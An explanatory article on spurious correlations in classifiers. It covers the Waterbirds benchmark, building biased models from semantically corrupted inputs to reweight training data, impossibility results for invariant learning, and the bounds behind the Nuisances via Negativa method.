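# Corrupting semantic content to build biased models for robust training

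## Spurious correlations and the idea of a deliberately biased model

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people later use the model. Photographs of cows usually show grass and photographs of penguins usually show snow, so a classifier can reach high accuracy by recognising the ground instead of the animal, and it will then mislabel a cow standing in snow. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives two other examples. In film reviews, a director's name can predict a favourable verdict in years when that director makes well-liked films. In chest X-rays, each hospital's way of taking the image leaves traces that correlate with pneumonia.

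One group of remedies for spurious correlations starts by deliberately training a biased model, which predicts the label from the misleading cue alone. Its predictions then steer the training of a main model away from that cue. It is difficult to build a model that has only the intended bias. One way is to destroy the meaningful content of the training inputs and train the biased model on what remains.

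### The Waterbirds benchmark

Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds, an artificial image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it to study backgrounds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of an existing set of bird photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to distinguish waterbirds, which are seabirds and waterfowl, from landbirds, which are all other species. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

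The bird's shape is a semantic feature, meaning its relation to the label is the same in every setting of the task. The background is a nuisance, because its relation to the label changes between settings. These terms follow *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022), which generalized the corruption approach.

Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model f that minimises the average loss over the n training examples,

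(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and any feature that lowers this average is as good as any other. Average accuracy hides the consequence. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each pairing of label and nuisance, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Because they weighted the average by each group's share of the training set, a 40% error rate on waterbirds over land, 1.2% of the images, would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

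*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) reports accuracy for all four groups. It tunes its ERM model for worst-group accuracy, so the model's lowest group accuracy is higher.

| Bird | Background | Does the background point to the right label? | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Land | No | 72.6% |
| Landbird | Water | No | 73.3% |
| Waterbird | Water | Yes | 96.3% |
| Landbird | Land | Yes | 99.3% |

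Waterbirds exists in more than one version. Puli, Zhang and colleagues recut the images so that both types of bird are equally common and 90% of the training images show a bird on its matching background, and they reversed this relation in the test set. On that test set, ERM reached 66% overall accuracy, and a model trained on evenly mixed backgrounds reached 90%. These scores are not comparable with worst-group scores on the original version, which measure something different. Waterbirds is still in regular use. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes it as a widely used test of robustness, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds results on a copy with corrected labels.

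*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example bias-aligned if a rule based only on the nuisance would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if such a rule would get it wrong. A gull over the sea is bias-aligned, and a gull in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting. Every Waterbirds image is one or the other, but many real datasets also contain examples whose nuisance points to no particular label, which *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls bias-neutral. By that paper's threshold, the share of examples carrying a feature clearly linked to the label was 100% in the usual benchmarks, but only 8% in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which men and skateboards tend to appear together, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk scores that correlate with race.

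### Why a model that is wrong in a known way is useful

Suppose a model received only the type of background. By the proportions above, about 85% of the training images with water behind the bird show a waterbird, and fewer than 2% of those with land do. The model could do no better than predict these frequencies. It would classify 95% of the training set correctly and misclassify the roughly 240 images where bird and background do not match.

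The background model's output therefore sorts the training data without anyone looking at the birds. When it confidently predicts the right label, the background is enough to classify the image, so the main model's success on that image is no evidence that it has learned about birds. If it predicts the wrong label, the background is misleading, and the main model has to use something else in the image to find the right answer. Training the main model with more weight on the background model's errors and less on its easy successes weakens the link between background and label. The probability that the background model gives the correct label also indicates how much weight to add, since a waterbird on land (under 2%) is far more surprising than a landbird on water (about 15%).

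This method depends on the biased model using the nuisance and little else. If the model also recognises birds, it will correctly classify the clearest images of waterbirds on land, so these images, which are among the most instructive in the set, will get no extra weight. Its remaining errors will include birds that are merely small, blurred or oddly posed. Puli, Joshi and colleagues point out that giving such errors more weight changes the relation between the label and the semantic features, the one relation that should stay fixed. The main model then learns from data that misrepresent birds.

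### Three sources of a biased model

The most direct way to build a biased model is to use nuisance labels. If somebody has recorded the background of every image, or the hospital behind every X-ray, a model can learn to predict the label from that record. This doesn't require a neural network when the nuisance has few values. In one X-ray experiment, Puli, Joshi and colleagues grouped the images by hospital and averaged the labels in each group. But such records are rare. Liu and colleagues note that to label the nuisances in a collection of online comments, an annotator would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Someone must also have noticed the nuisance beforehand.

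An ordinary ERM model takes less work to obtain and can serve as the biased model, on the assumption that it has picked up the bias. Experiments by Nam and colleagues give this assumption some support. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to read the digits then reached only 50.3% accuracy on evenly mixed test images, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they instead trained the network to name the colour, with the digit as the bias, accuracy stayed near 100%. They concluded that a network picks up a bias only when the bias is easier to learn than the target, and that it does so early in training, before it learns the bias-conflicting examples. Their method amplifies this early reliance on the bias in the biased model. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, trains an ERM model for a limited time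 and gives more weight to the examples it misclassifies.

On Waterbirds, the bias of an ERM model depends heavily on how long it is trained. Sagawa and colleagues stopped one ERM model after a single pass through the data. It scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% that a rule based only on the background would score. The model they trained to convergence reached 60.0% on the worst group, so it must have used the bird. Without group labels, nobody can tell which of these models they have.

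The errors of a well-tuned ERM model are also an imperfect guide. In Just Train Twice, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those images made up only 19.1% of all the errors. Waterbirds on water had a share of the errors 2.4 times their share of the training set, although their background points to the right label. The paper suggests this is probably because waterbirds of any kind are scarce, at 23% of the training images. Removing the waterbirds on water from the upweighted set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit seems to come from correcting class imbalance rather than from anything to do with backgrounds. The method also still relies on some nuisance labels. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5%.

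Bias-neutral examples make the problem worse. An ERM model can fit them only by learning the target feature, and it learns that feature thoroughly when they are the majority. Its loss on them is then low, so they get little weight in the main model's training, even though they teach the target feature without a misleading cue. Kuang and colleagues found that existing two-model methods often did worse than plain ERM on such data.

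Corrupted inputs, the remaining source, address this weakness by withholding the semantic features from the biased model, which then cannot learn them however long it trains. For example, cutting a Waterbirds image into small squares and shuffling them preserves the colour and texture of water but breaks up the bird's wings and webbed feet. A model that still predicts "waterbird" better than chance must be using something other than the bird's shape. Given the nuisance, the corrupted input must carry no information about the semantic features. It must also preserve the nuisance, since pure random noise would meet the first requirement but teach the model nothing.

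Corrupting semantic content requires knowing which features matter to the label, which is often easier than identifying the misleading ones, as someone must do to provide nuisance labels. A biologist can say that wings and feet distinguish a waterbird without listing every way photographers' habits might bias the images. But this knowledge must be correct, and the corruption must disrupt the relevant features. If a transformation leaves beaks recognisable, the biased model can still use them, which is the same fault the ERM model has.

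### How this differs from other data augmentation

Altering training inputs is an old practice, but ordinary data augmentation does it for nearly the opposite purpose to semantic corruption. An engineer flips, crops or slightly blurs a picture of a gull, keeps the label "waterbird", and adds the result to the training set. The alteration preserves the meaning, so the label remains true and the model learns to disregard the difference. A semantic corruption also keeps the label, but damages the picture so that it no longer supports that label. The biased model trains on these damaged images so that any success reveals reliance on a nuisance, while the main model trains on intact ones. Puli, Joshi and colleagues used random cropping and added noise as baselines to check that the benefit did not come from just any disturbance of the image.

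Counterfactual augmentation edits the meaning of an example and changes its label to match. For Waterbirds, this would mean replacing the gull with a woodpecker and keeping the sea. The best-known uses are in text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people revise pairs of sentences, where the first sentence (the premise) may entail or contradict the second (the hypothesis). Because the same hypothesis could now appear with two different labels, the accuracy of a model given only the hypothesis fell from 69% to 44%. The edited examples go into the main training set, where they directly break the spurious correlation.

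Good counterfactual edits are hard to make. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes the ideal edit as one that changes only the robust features, and notes that annotators who follow simple patterns may change only a few of them. Automating these edits is even harder for images. Puli, Joshi and colleagues give the example of turning a particular cat into a dog that resembles it, which takes far more than masking the cat out. Much of the practical case for corruption is that destroying meaning is easier than rewriting it. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "counterfactual augmentation" differently, for simulating changes to the spurious feature, such as which caregiver wrote a clinical note, while leaving the diagnosis alone.

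### From hand-made masks to a general method

The earliest corruptions, which were not yet called that, kept the part of the input where researchers knew a nuisance lay and discarded the rest. In 2019 Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson built a biased model for sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone. Puli, Zhang and colleagues did something similar with images in 2021. They removed the central 196 by 196 pixels from Waterbirds pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and treated the remaining frame, about 23% of the area, as the nuisance. This raised accuracy on the reversed test set from ERM's 66% to 83%. For pneumonia they used the four-pixel border of small X-rays, which contains no lung, and accuracy rose from 37% to 61%. That is a large gain, but 61% is still poor, perhaps because a scanner marks the whole image and not only its edge.

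In *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), Puli, Joshi and colleagues asked what the semantic features are and how to corrupt them, instead of where the nuisance is. Keeping only the frame or only the hypothesis became a special case of masking, one of several corruptions that also include shuffling patches or words and filtering out certain frequencies or brightness levels. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

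Anyone applying the method must first decide which features of the task are semantic, which cannot be determined from the training data. They then establish the conditions a corruption must meet and choose a particular transformation for images or text. Next, they train the biased model and check what it has learned before training the main model. Finally, they evaluate the main model on data where the nuisance no longer has the same relationship to the label, and compare it with models trained using the other sources of bias.

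## Deciding which features are semantic, and why the data cannot decide it

Calling a bird's shape semantic means claiming that its relation to the label is the same in every setting, so one must first specify which settings count. Puli and colleagues do this with a nuisance-varying family, a set of probability distributions that differ only in how the nuisance depends on the label. Let y be the label, x* the semantic features, z the nuisance and x the whole input. Every member p_D of the family then has the form

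p_D(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) p_D(z | y) p(x | z, x*).

The factor p(y, x*) covers how common each label is and which semantic features go with it. It is the same in every member, so waterbirds always make up the same share of the images and always have webbed feet. Only p_D(z | y), the factor with the subscript D, may vary. In Waterbirds it is the proportion of each type of bird that appears on each background, which differs between the training and test sets. The last factor, p(x | z, x*), describes how a bird and a background combine into a picture, and it also stays fixed.

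Because the nuisance z depends only on the label y, it is independent of the semantic features given y. Among waterbirds, a pelican must be no more likely than a duck to have the sea behind it. Images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds can meet this condition, but nature photographs usually don't.

Puli and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that x* = e(x) for some function e, so the input always determines the semantic features, although the learner knows neither x* nor e. A photograph in which reeds hide the bird violates this first assumption. The second is that x carries no information about y beyond what x* and z contain, so the semantic features and the nuisance together account for everything in the image that helps predict the label.

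These assumptions are enough to build a robust model if the training data include z. One can reweight the data to make the label and nuisance independent, which gives the nuisance-randomised distribution. The ideal predictor under this distribution has the lowest error of all predictors whose error is the same on every member of the family. Without z or some other outside knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee better-than-chance performance.

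### Two families with identical training data

Puli and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1. For any learning algorithm, there is a nuisance-varying family in which the algorithm, trained on inputs and labels from one member, is at most 50% accurate on some other member. The nuisance-randomised predictor is 90% accurate on every member of that family.

The proof needs only two binary features. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The semantic feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the nuisance feature matches it with probability ρ. The input is a pair of numbers, left and right. In family L the left number is the semantic feature and the right one is the nuisance, and in family R they are swapped. Each family has one member for each value of ρ from 0 to 1.

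Suppose the training data comes from the member with ρ = 0.9. In both families, both numbers match the label in 81% of examples, only the left one does in 9%, only the right one in 9%, and neither in 1%. The two families produce exactly the same training distribution, so collecting more examples would not help tell them apart. Training accuracy doesn't help either, because it is 90% whether a model follows the left number, follows the right number, predicts +1 when either is +1, or predicts +1 only when both are.

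Four possible inputs with two possible answers each make 16 possible predictors. Puli and colleagues compute the accuracy of all of them on the two extreme members of family L. One predictor answers +1 when either number is +1. If the nuisance is always wrong, this predictor correctly classifies the 90% of positive examples whose left number is +1, but it misclassifies every negative example, because the right number is then +1. Its accuracy is therefore 45%.

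| Rule | Number of such rules | Accuracy when the nuisance is always wrong (ρ = 0) | Accuracy when the nuisance is always right (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the left number | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Do the opposite of the left number | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Follow the right number | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Do the opposite of the right number | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Always give the same answer | 2 | 50% | 50% |
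| Answer by whether the two numbers are equal | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Predict +1 if either number is +1, or only if both are | 2 | 45% | 95% |
| As above, with the right number's sign reversed | 2 | 95% | 45% |
| As above, with the left number's sign reversed | 2 | 5% | 55% |
| As above, with both signs reversed | 2 | 55% | 5% |

Only the rule that follows the left number beats chance in both columns. It scores 90% throughout family L because the left number's relation to the label there doesn't depend on ρ. But in family R the left number is the nuisance, and when ρ = 0 it always has the wrong sign, so the rule scores 0%. An algorithm that learns this rule therefore fails in family R, while learning any other rule leads to failure somewhere in family L.

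Choosing a rule at random does not solve the problem. If the extreme members of both families are weighted at 45% each for ρ = 0 and 5% each for ρ = 1, all 16 rules average exactly 50%, and so does any mixture of them.

### What the theorem leaves open

This is a worst-case result. For each algorithm there is some family on which it fails, but the same algorithm may score 90% on another. The 0% also comes from the most extreme shift possible. A model that follows the nuisance has accuracy ρ, so if ρ fell from 0.9 to 0.8, its accuracy would drop by only ten points.

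The proof also relies on an exact tie between the two features, which many benchmarks don't have. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the case where the core features predict the training labels perfectly and the spurious ones do so imperfectly. In Waterbirds, for example, the background predicts the wrong label for 5% of the training images. A learner that preferred the most reliable feature would choose the bird, provided it did not memorise the exceptions. But this preference is an assumption about the task, and it can be wrong. Generative classifiers, which model what the inputs of each class look like, have such a preference. In the simulations of *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), they used the spurious feature more as the core feature became less reliable.

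The theorem also does not rank the kinds of outside knowledge that could help. In the two-number example, a record of the nuisance would resolve the ambiguity, and so would being told that the left number is the meaningful one. Which is easier to obtain or more trustworthy depends on the task.

### Other impossibility results and the answers to them

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for features that are not equally predictive. It considers data merged from two environments, meaning two sets of conditions under which examples were collected. In the merged data, one feature matches the label 75% of the time and the other 85%. The weaker feature may be stable at 75%, while the stronger one matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or the stronger feature may be stable at 85%, while the weaker one matches 70% of the time in one environment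 and 80% in the other. Both cases give the same merged data, so preferring the more predictive feature is right in one case and wrong in the other.

They tested this on two sets of coloured handwritten digits. The feature with a stable relation to the label was shape in one set and colour in the other. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
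|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, amplifies a network's early bias. Environment inference, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), sorts the training examples into groups so that the spurious features differ as much as possible between groups. It appears to solve the problem on the usual benchmark, where shape is the stable feature, but it fails badly when colour is the stable feature. Only invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, did well in both cases, and it was given the environment labels.

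The problem also arises with graph data. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example where the parameter tying the stable part of a graph to the label is 0.2 in both environments, while the misleading part's parameter is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. When the environments are merged, both parameters are 0.2, so they no longer distinguish the two parts. The paper avoids this by assuming that one kind of part is consistently tied more strongly to the label than the other, which nobody can verify without further assumptions.

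Later methods avoid the impossibility by adding information or assumptions. Lin and colleagues themselves use an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of a photograph, to divide the data into environments. Once the stable features are known, the variable must give no further information about the label. For every spurious feature, some division based on the variable must also produce environments in which that feature's relation to the label differs. They prove that their method needs both conditions, so a cause or an effect of the label is a bad choice of variable. When they tested the method on recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities, where smiling correlated with gender, worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute, no better than ERM, and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with gender labels reached 75.0%.

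Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, look for the auxiliary variable among the input features. They select features that are independent of the label, which anyone can check in the data, and use them to infer the environments. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because they have to assume that such features exist, that these features correlate with the spurious ones, and that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the underlying causal graph. In the example of Puli and colleagues, both numbers match the label 90% of the time, so neither could serve as the auxiliary variable.

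Another answer is to prefer simple rules. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, connect the problem to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If "grue" means green until 2030 and blue afterwards, every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. They favour rules that depend on few features, and prove that such rules carry over to new data if the features used by the learned rule and the true rule are jointly distributed as in training. This preference excludes "grue", which depends on the date as well as the emerald. It doesn't help a model choose between a bird and its background, because a rule based on either can be equally simple. The proof also doesn't apply if the pairing of birds and backgrounds changes, because the joint distribution then differs from training.

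Even environment labels are not always enough to identify the stable features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data if the environments don't differ in the right ways. It also constructs cases where exhaustive search would find the stable features from a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under suitable conditions on the environments, any set of features that contains all direct causes of the label and none of its effects passes the test of invariance, though only the smallest such set is unique.

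### What one must know to call a feature semantic

Semantic corruption relies on a person's judgement about which features are semantic, including in settings for which there may be no data. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without such domain knowledge. In his example, "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also keeps the review positive, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

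To decide whether a feature is semantic, we can ask whether its link with the label would hold in other places, at other times and with other people, and whether changing the feature would change the correct label. The answers depend on the task, not on how strong the correlation is in the training data. For example, colour is a nuisance feature when the task is to read digits, but it is the target when the task is to sort them by colour.

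A small beak is semantic if it distinguishes the two types of bird in the same way everywhere, even though it contributes little to the bird's overall outline. Someone who equates semantics with large-scale shape would leave it out. If the corruption leaves the beak visible to the biased model, the main model will learn to avoid a good cue.

The opposite mistake is to assume that anything shaped like an object must be semantic. Puli and colleagues mention dogs, which may appear beside cows more often than beside penguins. A dog has a head, legs and an outline, just as a cow does, but it is a nuisance because removing it doesn't change what the other animal is, and the correlation may not hold elsewhere. If a corruption destroys the dog along with the cow, the biased model cannot learn the correlation, and the main model may still rely on it.

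Negation words are harder to classify. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis is that it will not grow, the right label depends on the "not". But "not" in the hypothesis often appears with the label "contradiction", and researchers commonly treat it as a nuisance.

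Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such cases with two quantities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the label, in an example that has both the feature and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label, in an example that has neither. A director's name in a film review is low on both, while a negation word has high necessity but low sufficiency. Both quantities are averages over contexts, so single examples can differ. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", for instance, the film title matters to the verdict. Measuring the quantities exactly requires people to label altered sentences, though Joshi and colleagues think domain knowledge is often enough to judge whether each quantity is high or low.

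The distinction matters in training. Joshi and colleagues compared exclamation marks, which they had artificially linked to a label, with word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Overlap, like negation, is necessary but not sufficient. For each feature, they split the examples into two groups, with and without exclamation marks or with high and low overlap. They balanced the labels within each group, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Performance hardly changed between the groups with and without exclamation marks, but models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially where the right answer was entailment. Erasing overlap from a model's internal representation also caused a large drop in accuracy, while erasing the punctuation did not.

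For negation, then, it is sensible to divide the feature. The effect of "not" on the hypothesis's meaning is semantic. The mere presence of a negation word is a nuisance, because crowdworkers tend to write contradictions by negating the premise. A model should learn that "not" matters without predicting "contradiction" whenever it appears.

### Tasks that do not fit the family

Dividing negation in this way puts it outside the nuisance-varying family, in which the nuisance must depend only on the label. Even among sentence pairs with the same label, whether a hypothesis contains "not" depends partly on the hypothesis's meaning.

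The same can happen with photographs. Seabirds and waterfowl are both waterbirds, but real photographs would show seabirds more often over the ocean and waterfowl more often on lakes. If somebody reweights the images until "waterbird" is independent of the type of background, waterfowl are still associated with lakes within the waterbird class, and a model can still benefit from that link. Zhou and colleagues define the problem more broadly, letting the spurious features depend directly on the stable ones and letting that dependence change between environments.

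Image formation can change too. Puli and colleagues note that only some X-ray scanners show the air in the lungs as white. If the nuisance z is the hospital, and a hospital replaces its scanner, z stays the same but the images look different, so p(x | z, x*) has changed. Defining the nuisance as the scanner would bring this case back into the family, but this would help little if the training data included no images from the new scanner.

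The factor p(y, x*) can also change. A clinic with older patients may see more enlarged hearts, which changes how common the label is. If radiologists lower the threshold at which they call a heart enlarged, the relation between heart size and the label changes as well, and heart size no longer meets the definition of a semantic feature. Removing a model's reliance on the scanner would not correct for either change.

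## The conditions a corruption must meet

Puli and colleagues use a definition and an inequality to state exactly when a corrupted input is as useful as a record of the nuisance, assuming that every setting of the task belongs to one nuisance-varying family. The definition covers only the removal of semantic features. The requirement that the corruption also keep the nuisance appears only in the last sentence of the inequality's statement, where it is easy to overlook.

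### Removing the bird and keeping the background

A corruption is a function T(x, δ) of the input x and some outside noise δ, such as the random order in which a program shuffles the squares of an image. The noise must be independent of the label, the nuisance, the input and the semantic features, so it can hide information but never add any. Puli and colleagues call T a semantic corruption if

T(x, δ) ⊥ x* | z for every member p_D of the family,

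where ⊥ stands for "is independent of" and the bar for "given". Someone who already knows the background then learns nothing about the bird from the corrupted picture.

The condition would be too strict without the words "given z". In the Waterbirds training set, a picture of water with the bird cut out is good evidence that the bird had webbed feet, because most birds on water are waterbirds. A useful corruption preserves this indirect evidence, and the definition rules out only evidence beyond it.

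The condition holds for every member of the family if it holds in training data that contain every combination of semantic features and nuisance. This is because how T relates to the bird and the background depends on p(x | z, x*), which all members share.

The definition also implies that T adds nothing about the label once z is known. In the family, the input is related to the label only through x* and z, so a corrupted input that adds nothing about x* cannot add anything about y:

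p(y | T, z) = p(y | z).

An image of pure random noise passes this test, and so does a blank one. The second requirement excludes them. In the training distribution, the label must be independent of the nuisance given the corrupted input:

p(y | T, z) = p(y | T).

T must preserve whatever in the background helps predict the label, so that someone who has seen the corrupted picture could not predict the label any better after being told the background. T can lose other details of the nuisance. For example, if lakes and oceans predict waterbirds equally well in the training data, making them indistinguishable does no harm. The uncorrupted picture meets this second requirement because it shows the background, but it fails the first.

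When both requirements hold, the two equations together give p(y | T) = p(y | z). A biased model that has learned the label frequencies exactly then makes the same predictions from corrupted pictures as it would from a list of their backgrounds.

### The nuisance-randomised distribution and its weights

The purpose of these predictions is to approximate data in which the background no longer predicts the bird. The nuisance-randomised distribution is

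p⊥(y, z, x) = p(y) p_tr(z) p(x | y, z),

where p_tr is the training distribution. It keeps the overall share of each label and each background but pairs them at random. The training distribution differs from it in one factor, with p_tr(y | z) in place of p(y). Giving each training example the weight

p(y) / p_tr(y | z)

therefore turns the one into the other.

In Waterbirds, waterbirds make up 23% of the training images but only 1.6% of those with a land background. Each waterbird on land gets a weight of about 15, so the 56 such images count as much as 825 unweighted images. Each landbird on water gets a weight of about 5. The two common combinations get less weight, about 0.8 for landbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water.

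Epidemiologists use the same ratio to compare treatments that doctors did not assign at random. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* describes weights of the form P(A) / P(A | L), where A is the treatment a patient received and L is the patient's measured characteristics. In the weighted sample, those characteristics are balanced across treatment groups. In semantic corruption, the label corresponds to the treatment and the nuisance to the characteristics.

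Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use equivalent weights and prove that the best predictor under p⊥ depends on x* alone, so its error is the same in every member of the family. They note that with a finite dataset, reweighting alone typically gives high variance, which they reduce by penalizing representations that differ between backgrounds.

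The argument works only if the input determines x*. Puli and colleagues did not assume this in their 2021 paper, which gives an example where reweighting is not enough. The input consists of two noisy measurements, one of y − z and one of y + z, so each depends on both the label and the nuisance. When z is unrelated to y, as in nuisance-randomised data, y + z tends to rise with y, and a model trained on that data will use it. In another setting where z tends to equal −2y, y + z falls as y rises, and the model can do worse than one that ignores the input. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues add a penalty that favours representations for which z gives no further information about the label once the representation is known.

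They tested the full method on coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. The colour matched the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while the digit matched the label in 75% of both. They used the most intense pixel as the nuisance. It shows the colour and almost nothing of the digit's shape, so it comes close to meeting both requirements. On the test images, ERM scored 10% and the reweighted model scored 75%, the highest score possible without using colour.

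When a nuisance takes only a few values, one can find p_tr(y | z) by counting, but richer nuisances need a model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting, which shuffles the labels among the nuisance records, trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs from real ones, and converts the classifier's odds into weights. According to the paper, this handles nuisances with many continuous dimensions, whereas methods that sort examples into groups often struggle when some groups are small.

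### How far an imperfect corruption falls short

Without nuisance labels, one has to replace p_tr(y | z) in the weights with p_tr(y | T), the prediction of a biased model trained on corrupted inputs. The weighted data then follow a distribution p_T(y, x), which may differ from p⊥(y, x). Puli and colleagues measure the difference by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all labels and inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap.

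Their Proposition 1 bounds this distance with two quantities. Both are averages under the nuisance-randomised distribution and over the noise δ:

ε² = E[(p_tr(y | T) − p_tr(y | z))²]

m² ≥ E[1 / p_tr(y | T)²].

Under the proposition, the L1 distance between p⊥(y, x) and p_T(y, x) is at most mε. Here ε is the typical gap between the biased model being used and the one that could be built with nuisance labels, and m is a limit on the typical size of the inverse probabilities in the weights.

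The proof is short. The two distributions apply different weights to the same training data, so their difference at any label and input is an integral over z, averaged over δ, of

p_tr(y) p_tr(y, z, x) [1 / p_tr(y | z) − 1 / p_tr(y | T)].

Over a common denominator, the bracket becomes

[p_tr(y | T) − p_tr(y | z)] / [p_tr(y | z) p_tr(y | T)].

The factor p_tr(y) p_tr(y, z, x) / p_tr(y | z) is exactly p⊥(y, z, x), so it turns the expression into an average under the nuisance-randomised distribution. Moving the absolute value inside the integral can only increase the total. This gives

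L1 distance ≤ E[ |p_tr(y | T) − p_tr(y | z)| × 1 / p_tr(y | T) ].

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of its two factors' root-mean-square values. The root-mean-square of the gap is ε, and that of the inverse probability is at most m.

This derivation does not require T to be a semantic corruption, so the bound holds for any transformation, including bad ones. If T meets both requirements, p_tr(y | T) equals p_tr(y | z), which makes ε zero and the two distributions identical.

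A small L1 distance limits how much error training on the wrong distribution can add. If two distributions are a distance d apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most d/2. A classifier making an error is such an event, so its error rate under p⊥ is at most mε/2 above its error rate on the reweighted data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the L1 distance in a related bound for models trained in one domain and used in another, and names two drawbacks. The distance between arbitrary distributions cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples. It is also needlessly strict, because it covers every possible event and not only the errors that the models in question could make. Proposition 1 has both drawbacks, so although it explains what makes a corruption good or bad, it cannot certify a particular one.

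### Why the inverse probabilities must stay moderate

A bound on m requires overlap, meaning that every label must have a reasonable chance of occurring with every value of T. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, weighting can't make up for their absence. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* gives the same kind of rule for medical data: the weights exist only if every patient group has a nonzero chance of receiving each treatment. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a few examples then dominate the training. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri point out simple cases where weighting fails, and prove learning guarantees for unbounded weights whose second moment is bounded. Puli and colleagues make a similar assumption, that m is finite.

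Overlap is harder to achieve when T is a whole image than when it is a single background label. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analyse the corresponding problem in causal inference. Recording more about each patient makes the record more likely to include every confounding factor, but it also makes the treatment more predictable. They prove that if the probability of treatment always lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can guess the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. For corruptions, this means that if a biased model classifies 99% of fresh examples correctly, then for some corrupted inputs, one of the labels must have a probability of 1% or less. When that label occurs, its inverse probability is at least 100.

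A corruption that preserves more of a strongly predictive nuisance thus reduces ε but tends to raise m. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a case in which many dimensions do no harm, because the treatment depends on the measurements only through a summary that itself has overlap. An ideal corruption fits this case. A shuffled Waterbirds image contains as many pixel values as the original, but if both requirements hold, only its background matters to the label, so m is no larger than it would be with background labels.

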